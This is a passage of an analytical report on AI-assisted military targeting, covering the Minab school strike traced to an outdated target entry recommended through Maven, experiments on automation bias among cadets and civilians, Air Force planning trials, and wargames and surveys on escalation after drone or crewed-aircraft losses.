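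Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that there will be mistakes because operators have so little time to review the intelligence. A long target list would probably contain some mistakes even if staff were careful. If 999 in every 1,000 entries are right and errors are independent, a list of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one false target, and a list of 13,000 will contain 13 on average.

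### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood within the walled compound of a Revolutionary Guard base. The building had been part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. On 28 February, a school day, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff telephoned parents to fetch their children early. Many children were still there when missiles hit at least five buildings in the compound. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives a toll of at least 175.

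The mistake began with a target record that had gone uncorrected for years. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, The Decoder reports, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. American analysts had once classified the Minab building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had recognised the building as a school, but that the people who developed the target did not know this.

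Old imagery cannot fully explain the strike on the school. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which dates them to about 2019. The school already existed by then, and one analyst had identified it as a school. Albergotti mentions new walls and a separate entrance that were visible to satellites, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The information that would have saved the school was easy to get and in some cases public, but it never reached the record that everyone else relied on.

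A second list, the Pentagon's no-strike list of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites, might have caught the error. An office called the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating it, but the work stopped after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary and cut the office sharply, according to Wes Bryant, who led its assessments of civilian harm. Bryant also said that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date, so the cuts removed people whose job was to fix an existing problem.

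EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the strike, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. Bloomberg found that military records still labelled the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Staff using Maven prepared lists of proposed targets in minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. No civilian-harm specialist assessed the school, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* likewise describes reports that Maven adopted a wrong classification from a database.

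Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some reportedly expected the software to flag inconsistencies by itself. That would have been reasonable if Maven could compare the target entry with the 2019 note. If the note was not connected to Maven, just as it was not connected to the database, the software could not have detected the inconsistency, and the lack of a warning was no evidence that the entry was correct. An analyst who mistook the lack of a warning for a successful check would have had less reason to check the entry independently.

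Commanders also had a more explicit warning. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior officers bypassed notices in critical databases that the intelligence on potential Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. Here the doubt reached people with authority, who set it aside, whereas the usual fear is that an analyst's doubt will disappear as a file moves through the system. In fairness to the officers, such a warning shows how old a record is, not what is wrong with it. If hundreds of entries carried the same notice, commanders could not have used it to identify which of them was a school.

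Two later checks, target vetting and a final look at the target, could still have stopped the strike. US doctrine makes vetting optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command requested it. In the final look, even a recent photograph might have shown an empty yard, because the 48 hours before the strike fell mostly on a Thursday and a Friday, when most Iranian schools close. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally have sent the site for a computer comparison of old and new images, so the software best suited to detecting the change would have run only after a person had noticed something odd.

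Central Command officers produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report that Middle East Eye relayed. The building passed through several stages of targeting, most of which seem to have relied on one old classification. NATO made a similar mistake in Belgrade in 1999, when reviewers checked a target against databases that still held the Chinese embassy's old address. Maven would have put such an entry in front of a commander faster, and the entry's age would not have made it look less certain.

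### The inquiries

Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial internal US military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible for the school strike in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A few days later, Turse described the cause as a "targeting error". On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). President Trump said in the summer that he did not think the United States was responsible, but later said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible.

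A general from outside Central Command led the formal investigation. He or she submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since. Democratic senators demanded the findings in July. In October, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) relayed a report that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. O'Connor found the inquiry still unpublished on 26 November, after the elections. By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for, and explain, an American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

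The delay also affected the conduct of the war. Analysts normally assess a strike in three stages, and the third is a thorough review of all the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. A US official told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Other sources said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews, although commanders still choosing targets could have used the information to avoid repeating the error.

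Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards. He considers this more dangerous than the division of work between people and machines, because a force that does not assess the results cannot know whether its tools are helping. Minab partly supports his view. A thousand strikes in a day could have given Central Command an unusually good sample for measuring how often its target entries were wrong. Central Command has not published such a measurement, if it has made one.

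The only public official findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a group of independent experts led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain. The mission found that two cruise missiles hit the school and counted 157 dead. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, ruling out both an errant missile and collateral damage from the attack on the Guard base next door. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them. According to Shalev, investigators had written to Washington three times without receiving a reply.

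*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, describes the mission as finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. This description is easy to misread, because a crew can aim precisely at a building and be wrong about what it is. The mission's conclusion about the aim point fits the account of a stale database rather well, since a missile that lands where its crew aimed it suggests an error in the target file rather than a faulty weapon. An honest mistake about the building would not by itself settle whether the failure to check that file was a crime.

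### Old data or misplaced trust

In the days after the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the analysts who had built the target list. They argued that the compound was a deliberate target, one that staff choose in advance, and that AI mainly helps the armed forces find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human analysts, and a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

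This is a strong argument about where the mistake came from, and later reporting supports it, but it is weaker as a defence of how the staff used the software. After Albergotti wrote in March, Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the internal review, described Maven recommending the site and staff trusting the recommendation too much. An AI system could have searched the internet for the school, but this adds little to the defence because nothing in the public record indicates that anyone set Maven to do so.

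Palantir has denied responsibility for the data. The public evidence gives this some support, because the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database and the wrong entry was years older than the war. But that does not settle who is responsible for how the software handles old data. Designers could show the age of each record beside the recommendation, or block the recommendation until someone has confirmed an old entry. Lewis places much of the blame for such omissions on militaries, saying they rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. The databases did carry warnings about age, but it is unclear whether Maven displayed them.

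David Petraeus, a retired general who once ran Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person made the final decision. This was his personal assessment, not a finding of the inquiry, but it agrees with Bloomberg's account, which describes Maven as informing a human decision and does not claim that the software ordered or carried out the attack. The disagreement is mostly about how reassuring it is to have a person make the final decision.

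The old data look like a more basic cause of the strike than Maven. The false entry would still have been on the list without Maven, and commanders in a hurry might well have struck the building anyway. Maven would presumably not have recommended the building if the entry had been correct. But Maven probably made the error more likely to survive, because it shortened the work in which someone might have found it and gave some staff the impression that the software had already checked the target. The size of this effect can't be estimated without the Pentagon's report. In Lewis's experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that type of error.

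Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, seems to hold both views. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that the targeting profession had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He also warned Albergotti that people may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review. These two problems make each other worse, because a force with few experienced targeting officers stands to gain the most from software that does their work but is also the least able to tell when the software is wrong.

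### Approval of a false target

Minab was a mistakenly authorised strike, in the terms used for the invented launcher. The available evidence suggests that the people who ordered it had the authority to do so and believed the building was military. Human Rights Watch (2026) responded by arguing that targeting decisions should never rest solely on automated or AI-generated recommendations. The principle is sound, but Central Command could plausibly say it followed it, because analysts, lawyers and commanders all had a place in the process. Their involvement did not prevent the strike because the information in front of them was wrong.

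Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington raised a similar concern on 16 September, saying that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Authenticating a target means establishing that it is what the file describes, which is separate from approving the strike. Minab suggests that a force can keep human approval while losing much of this authentication.

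The case is poor evidence about whether such an error would start or widen a war. The United States and Israel had already begun a large attack on Iran and had struck its leadership the same day. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman called the school strike a deliberate slaughter of children, and Iran's negotiators later named their team "Minab 168", so the attack clearly mattered to how Iran presented the war. But nobody can separate its effect on Iranian decisions from that of a thousand other strikes. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, and the school had no part in Iran's missile forces, warning systems or command.

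The same failure in the records could occur at a site that holds nuclear-capable missiles. Suppose a database still lists a garrison as an ordinary artillery base several years after such missiles have moved in, and the one analyst who noticed the new shelters recorded them in the wrong tool. A DSS could recommend striking the garrison on the first day of a limited conventional campaign, and a commander could approve the strike in good faith. The attacker would then have to persuade a nuclear-armed government, perhaps within hours, that it had not known what was there. By comparison, the United States had still not published its explanation for the strike on the school in Minab nine months afterward.

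## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

People approved the target at Minab, and the school was still hit. One strike is not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss such an error. Psychologists can estimate the rate by giving people a task and some wrong advice, then counting how many accept it.

Researchers test for two opposite failings in these experiments. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, when a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission, when a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is good reason to think the machine is more reliable. Both can lead to deaths, as when Patriot crews trusted their software too much in 2003 and when the Vincennes crew shot down an airliner that their system had tracked correctly.

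### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Two of the main studies use the same aircraft identification task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave it to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants checked the wings, wing tips and tail of a pictured aircraft to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of the real rounds, they then received a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied who gave the advice, whether that adviser had completed extensive testing and training or was still undergoing it, and whether the advice was right.

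Horowitz and Kahn's best-known claim is that automation bias peaks among people who know a little about AI. They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, using quiz answers, experience with the technology and how much the person had heard about it. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after 20 per cent of AI suggestions. This rate rose to a peak of 25 per cent as background increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the most. They compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject.

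The evidence for this peak is weaker than it sounds, because the rise is only five points and the peak's location is uncertain. The raw switching rate was highest near the average score of about 0.22, but the curve from the published coefficients peaks at about 0.42, and at least three-quarters of respondents scored below that. The same coefficients show that the 16 per cent figure is for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, roughly the highest actual score, the model predicts about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background.

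Much of the machine's advice was correct, so people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one used it well. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased. This increase is better evidence for teaching people about AI than the curve is.

### West Point cadets

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

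The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to be out of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it in 8.3 per cent of rounds (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and civilians in 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and background in AI.

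Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent, so the groups hardly differed in algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to accept good advice. Both figures are probably too high. The cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, about as many as the design would produce if every easier round with an AI adviser counted, whether or not the adviser disagreed with the cadet. If the advice was right in half of those rounds, cadets "rejected" correct advice almost nine times in ten. People who scored 77 per cent in practice cannot have disagreed with correct advice that often. Many had presumably already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues do concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

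Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' advantage, but they did not test this. A difference in skill could also explain it. The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick with their first answer. The gap remained after adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before chatbots were common.

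The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction. The paper treats this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random however the adviser was described, so the cadets were trusting an assurance. The same habit would serve an officer well if test reports were honest, but badly if a supplier exaggerated them.

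### When the evidence has gone

A study with a harder task found far more deference. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed 135 people sets of eight aerial pictures. Each picture appeared for 0.65 seconds, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to recall which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random. The person then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

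When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent. Those who changed their answer were no more confident afterwards (about 48 out of 100 both times), so they seem to have followed the robot without becoming convinced that it was right.

The 58 per cent counts only cases of disagreement, so it is not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent. If the cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice, wrong advice contradicted them in about 77 per cent of rounds, and they changed their answers in roughly 11 per cent of those. That is still far below 58 per cent. Military training may account for some of the gap, but the tasks also differed. A cadet could check the wing tips again, whereas Holbrook and colleagues showed people a picture only briefly, so they had to rely on memory.

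In a strike chain, an analyst with live video is closer to the cadets' position, while a commander who sees a label, a confidence score and a target number is closer to the other position. The earlier calculation assumed that a reviewer passes 5 per cent of about 100 false alarms a day. At the cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent, about 8 would get through, and at 58 per cent, about 58 would. Neither rate can be applied directly to a real headquarters, but the difference suggests that a reviewer's access to the evidence matters at least as much as their character.

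### Time pressure and fatigue

Since a crisis leaves less time to check a machine's advice, several researchers have varied how long participants have to decide. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of the moral dilemmas. The researchers report no effect of the AI or the time limit on these rates.

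Using the AI and having less time both slightly reduced how responsible participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. Shortening the time from 15 to 4 seconds lowered the average from 73 to 71. Nobody has shown that changes this small make an officer check less carefully.

*Split-Second Decisions*, another experiment with cadets and officers as drone operators, included AI suggestions that were obviously wrong. AI support made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not strengthen the effect. The time-pressure result conflicts with earlier work that Salatino and colleagues describe. In a 2024 study by Tatasciore and Loft, people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice caught fewer errors in that advice when they had 12 seconds to decide than when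 they had 25.

The results may be compatible if the errors were of different kinds. A person can reject an absurd suggestion in four seconds, but a subtle mistake takes longer to find, so whether anyone finds it depends on the time limit. A crane mislabelled as a launcher is a subtle mistake, as was the entry for the school at Minab.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats, sometimes with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. An analyst's confidence may therefore be a less useful guide for a commander in the second week of a crisis, when the analyst is tired, than on the first day.

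### What senior officers say they would trust

Officers choose which systems to adopt and whether to follow their advice. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group. The number of participants is not in the article's main text.

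The method was a conjoint experiment, in which a researcher describes something by a list of features, varies them all at random and calculates how much each one affects the answer. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary. The officers rated their trust in each on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

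| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths at the highest level instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum instead of moderate precision | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High instead of medium contribution to the mission | +0.05 |

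The officers' trust did not depend on whether China or Russia also used the technology. This is mildly reassuring, since one fear is that commanders will accept a doubtful system because a rival has it. Trust fell further when strikes were fully autonomous. But the officers also trusted technology under purely manual control less than technology under shared control, so they were not simply hostile to machines.

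The study is weaker evidence about strategic deliberation than its framing suggests. The descriptions concern technology on the ground, in the air or in space, not software that advises a president, and Lushenko invites other researchers to test explicitly strategic decisions. Before rating the technology, the officers also learned how many civilians it had killed. A commander about to approve a strike has only a forecast of that number, often from the same software.

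Months of working with an adviser may also weaken people's stated caution. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) paired 62 US military cadets with an assistant for three months of command exercises. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imagined war. After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

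The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes were not errors. The experiment also had no group that received no advice, so we cannot tell how many cadets would have changed their minds anyway. The robot and the person had almost equal influence, at 49 and 48 per cent. The West Point cadets likewise switched about as often for a human analyst as for an algorithm. People may be open to advice whoever gives it. If so, the special danger of a machine is less that it is persuasive than that central decision support can reach many people.

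### Machine-made plans in Las Vegas

The researchers scripted the advice in these experiments, but the US Air Force's 2025 trials, known as DASH, used working software from six companies and an in-house team. The tools in DASH 2 matched weapons to targets that somebody had already identified. DASH 3, in September, covered broader courses of action, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled, drifting ship. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that American, Canadian and British personnel worked on the same problems.

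| Trial | People alone | Software | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Software "on par" with people; 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | People 48% viable; best software 97% |

Major General Robert Claude gave the DASH 2 times and also warned that not all of the software's plans would work (Breaking Defense, 2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his measured account with the enthusiasm of the official release, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The release adds that a single adjustment would have raised the 70 per cent tool above 90 per cent, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. If 30 per cent of those were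 invalid, a crew would have to weed out some 90 bad plans from the 300 or so for each problem, and in practice it would look only at the few the software ranked highest.

The DASH 3 figures in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) are a serious argument for machine advice. More than half of the unaided human plans were not viable, so a commander who refused software would still get bad advice. However, the 97 per cent figure is for the best system, and the release gives no average for all seven. "Viable" here means tactically viable. The software weighed risk, fuel, timing and routes, and nothing in the release suggests that anybody scored a plan on how a rival would interpret it. Staff also had to add weather effects by hand.

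Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that she began as a sceptic and came to trust the software because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions". Her trust in a useful tool was sensible, but a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Crews might therefore be more likely to miss a bad plan when the tool is usually right. The releases do not give the number of bad plans the crews caught, which would settle this.

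### How far a survey resembles a command post

The aircraft task probably makes people look more vigilant than they would be at work. Participants had to answer before they saw the advice, so each had a view to defend, whereas Maven's analysts see the software's label first. The advice in the experiment was also wrong far more often than a fielded system's would be, and if Lyell and Coiera are right, long experience of good advice would make reviewers less suspicious.

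Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the task also did not test errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the software gives no warning. Testing these errors, rather than responses to bad advice, would better model the Minab staff who reportedly relied on the software to flag problems.

Other differences could make a real headquarters safer than these experiments suggest. A survey participant decides alone, in seconds, with nothing at stake. Several people review a strike on a fixed target. They have hours or days, know that lives depend on them and can ask for another picture. Their review helps less if they all rely on the same file. Fear could make their decisions better or worse. No ethics board will let a researcher convince officers that missiles are on the way, so researchers have the most trouble observing the behaviour that matters most in a nuclear crisis.

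The tasks also tested a narrow range of mistakes. In most, participants judged whether a target was hostile or whether the harm to civilians was acceptable. No task measured whether participants, shown a correctly identified launcher, considered whether it carried nuclear weapons or what its owner would do after losing it.

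## Wargames and surveys on escalation

In a wargame, players act as commanders or officials in a fictional crisis. They choose what their side will do, and a rival team or a script responds. The tasks described earlier did not include a response because they ended once the participant had decided whether to fire.

### A blockade directed by software

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a RAND wargame of a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published a step-by-step account of the game later that year.

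China began the game by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central decision support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on Laoshi. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their warships' missile defences to operate fully autonomously, while China watched and took no action.

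China's AI then directed a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare, using AI and ship-launched drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. The losses included an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. Nobody had died by this point, but the allies decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a submarine with its crew aboard. China fired missiles at the allied fleets around the islands, causing damage and casualties, and declared victory when the fleets withdrew out of range. The American side said that if the game had continued, it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

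RAND reports that players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve. This resembles Schelling's advice on threats, because a government that has let a machine decide when to fire can't easily be talked out of firing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) found some experimental support for the idea in *Out of the Loop*. They asked British members of Parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO. Nuclear threats that relied on automated launch seemed somewhat more credible or effective than threats that relied on people to launch, though the results varied between samples. But a rival cannot see a software setting unless somebody announces it or it changes how a ship behaves. China's lack of reaction to the autonomous missile defences could mean that the signal worked, that it failed or that nobody noticed it.

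RAND also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game, but the published sequence of events makes it hard to say exactly where. The best candidates are the attacks on the cargo ship and the submarine-hunting aircraft, which the Sasakawa Peace Foundation links to China's practice of leaving battlefield decisions to AI. But the foundation also blames two things that have little to do with speed: the Americans could not understand what the lone destroyer was for, and China may have thought attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk. The first deaths followed a choice by the allies, who by this account had time to consider it. The game therefore seems to be better evidence about misunderstanding than about machines acting too fast for people to keep up.

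RAND concluded more generally that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can intervene and losing machines gives less cause for revenge. It found escalation most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's position. The disadvantage of the allies' more cautious arrangement was that it left China to choose when to escalate.

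All this comes from one game, which shows that players can get from an odd blockade to a missile attack without either side planning it, but not how often that would happen. Another group might have ignored the destroyer or called Beijing to ask about it.

### Twenty-nine players and an unknown algorithm

To learn whether AI itself changes players' decisions, researchers have to run the same crisis with and without some feature of the AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an early 2023 attempt with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally Orange had a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that one group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities and the other learned only that Purple had some.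 Purple followed a script in which it escalated regardless of what the players did.

In the opening round, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. Purple then fired cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, killing about 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. In the last round, Purple launched conventional strikes across the region, hitting targets that included Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. Players chose a military response to each attack, named the part of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, and rated the nuclear risk from 1 to 6.

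CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in opening strategy, choice of targets or estimate of nuclear risk, but it did find one in the last round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know chose a harsher conventional response, which they called "escalating to de-escalate". Even the second group stayed below the nuclear threshold after an attack on its own warning systems, which mildly supports Kroenig and Massa's view that leaders have other options.

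Both groups of players wanted more surveillance of Purple early in the crisis. The group that knew about Purple's AI worried that its automated warning system might not be able to distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation, and expected direct talks to reduce this danger. They also reasoned that the software's training data would include many surveillance flights and very few wars, so it would probably treat extra flights as routine. The other group feared that Purple would notice the flights and feel pressure to deploy its own forces, but decided that the information was worth the risk.

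The argument about training data is sensible but incomplete. A nervous government may lower its system's alarm threshold, and war is less rare in a crisis. A burst of flights near missile bases might also look quite unlike the routine patrols in the training data.

The lack of a difference in strategy proves very little, because there were only 29 players. If 5 of 15 players in one group and 5 of 14 in the other had chosen a strike, the shares would be 33 and 36 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 32 points higher in the first group to 37 points higher in the second. If ignorance of the rival's AI raised the share of officials who choose a harsh option from 30 to 50 per cent, which would matter a great deal in a crisis, a trial of this size would miss the effect about four times in five. The players also talked to others in their group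 before choosing, so their 29 answers contain less independent information than 29 separate interviews would.

Small numbers also weaken the one positive result, the harsher response to an unknown AI. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI made no difference to any of them and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 26 per cent. The effect is plausible and deserves another trial, but it could easily be due to chance.

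The biggest gap, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that Purple had AI in both groups. Comparing a known AI with an unknown one cannot show whether a crisis is more dangerous with AI than without it, so CSIS goes too far when it concludes that the technology "does not pose risks on its own". CSIS acknowledges that future games should include a rival without AI, more players, and more people from outside the United States. Because the rival was scripted, the game also could not test whether a spiral would develop between two sides.

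According to a critique in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, most wargames billed as analytic have too few runs and too few controls, largely because they are expensive. Senior officials also have little time to take part.

### The loss of a drone

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran seven games with 28 people who had military experience, a small sample that could still detect a very large effect. Each team of three to five acted as an American planning cell and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an MQ-1 drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that the four people aboard had died.

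All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a strike on Katunia, and none of the four drone teams did. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending a strike were the three that had lost a crew.

The teams' discussions help to explain the split. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator" (the MQ-1). The teams that had lost a crew talked about the dead, the need to recover the bodies and the message that weakness would send. Even so, they tried to limit the damage. One team chose to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace, and another chose military hangars to reduce the risk of killing people.

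Four people had died in one of the two versions, so the versions differed in more than whether a person was aboard. Lin-Greenberg separated the effect of a person's presence from the effect of a death in a survey of 158 American officers, who read that a rival had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. On average, officers wanted a stronger response to the loss of the crewed aircraft even when the pilot had been rescued, so they evidently regarded an attack on a person as a different kind of act from an attack on a drone.

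Lin-Greenberg also cites two real cases. In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019, President Trump canceled a strike after Iran shot down a Global Hawk drone, which also fits the pattern of milder responses to drone losses.

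The drone teams still took some action. One team planned to send fighters to escort later drones and threatened force if Katunia attacked again. The escorts would put pilots beside the next target, and the threat would commit the United States to respond if that drone were lost. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses could produce a harsher reaction, especially from a state with few drones. The games tested only a first loss outside a war, so they have little bearing on the American strikes that followed the loss of an MQ-1 during the 2026 Iran war.

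### Restraint and more frequent attacks

Karlik warned that a mild response to the loss of one uncrewed craft might invite attacks on others. *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*, a 2016 study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, measured both sides of this trade-off. It asked people three questions about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. The table gives the share of 259 Americans who approved of each action.

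| Proposed action | Drones | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Send aircraft into the disputed area, with a 50% chance of losing them | 52% | About 42% |
| Shoot down the rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shoot down the rival's next military plane, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

The drop in support for retaliation from 64 per cent for crewed aircraft to 23 per cent for drones, in the last row, is the restraint Lin-Greenberg found. But people were also readier to send drones into danger and much readier to shoot them down. As a very crude calculation, if each share were the chance that a government would go ahead, a proposal to send drones would lead to a shootdown 37 per cent of the time (0.52 × 0.72), compared with 19 per cent for crewed aircraft. It would lead to retaliation 8.6 per cent of the time, compared with 12.1 per cent for crewed aircraft.

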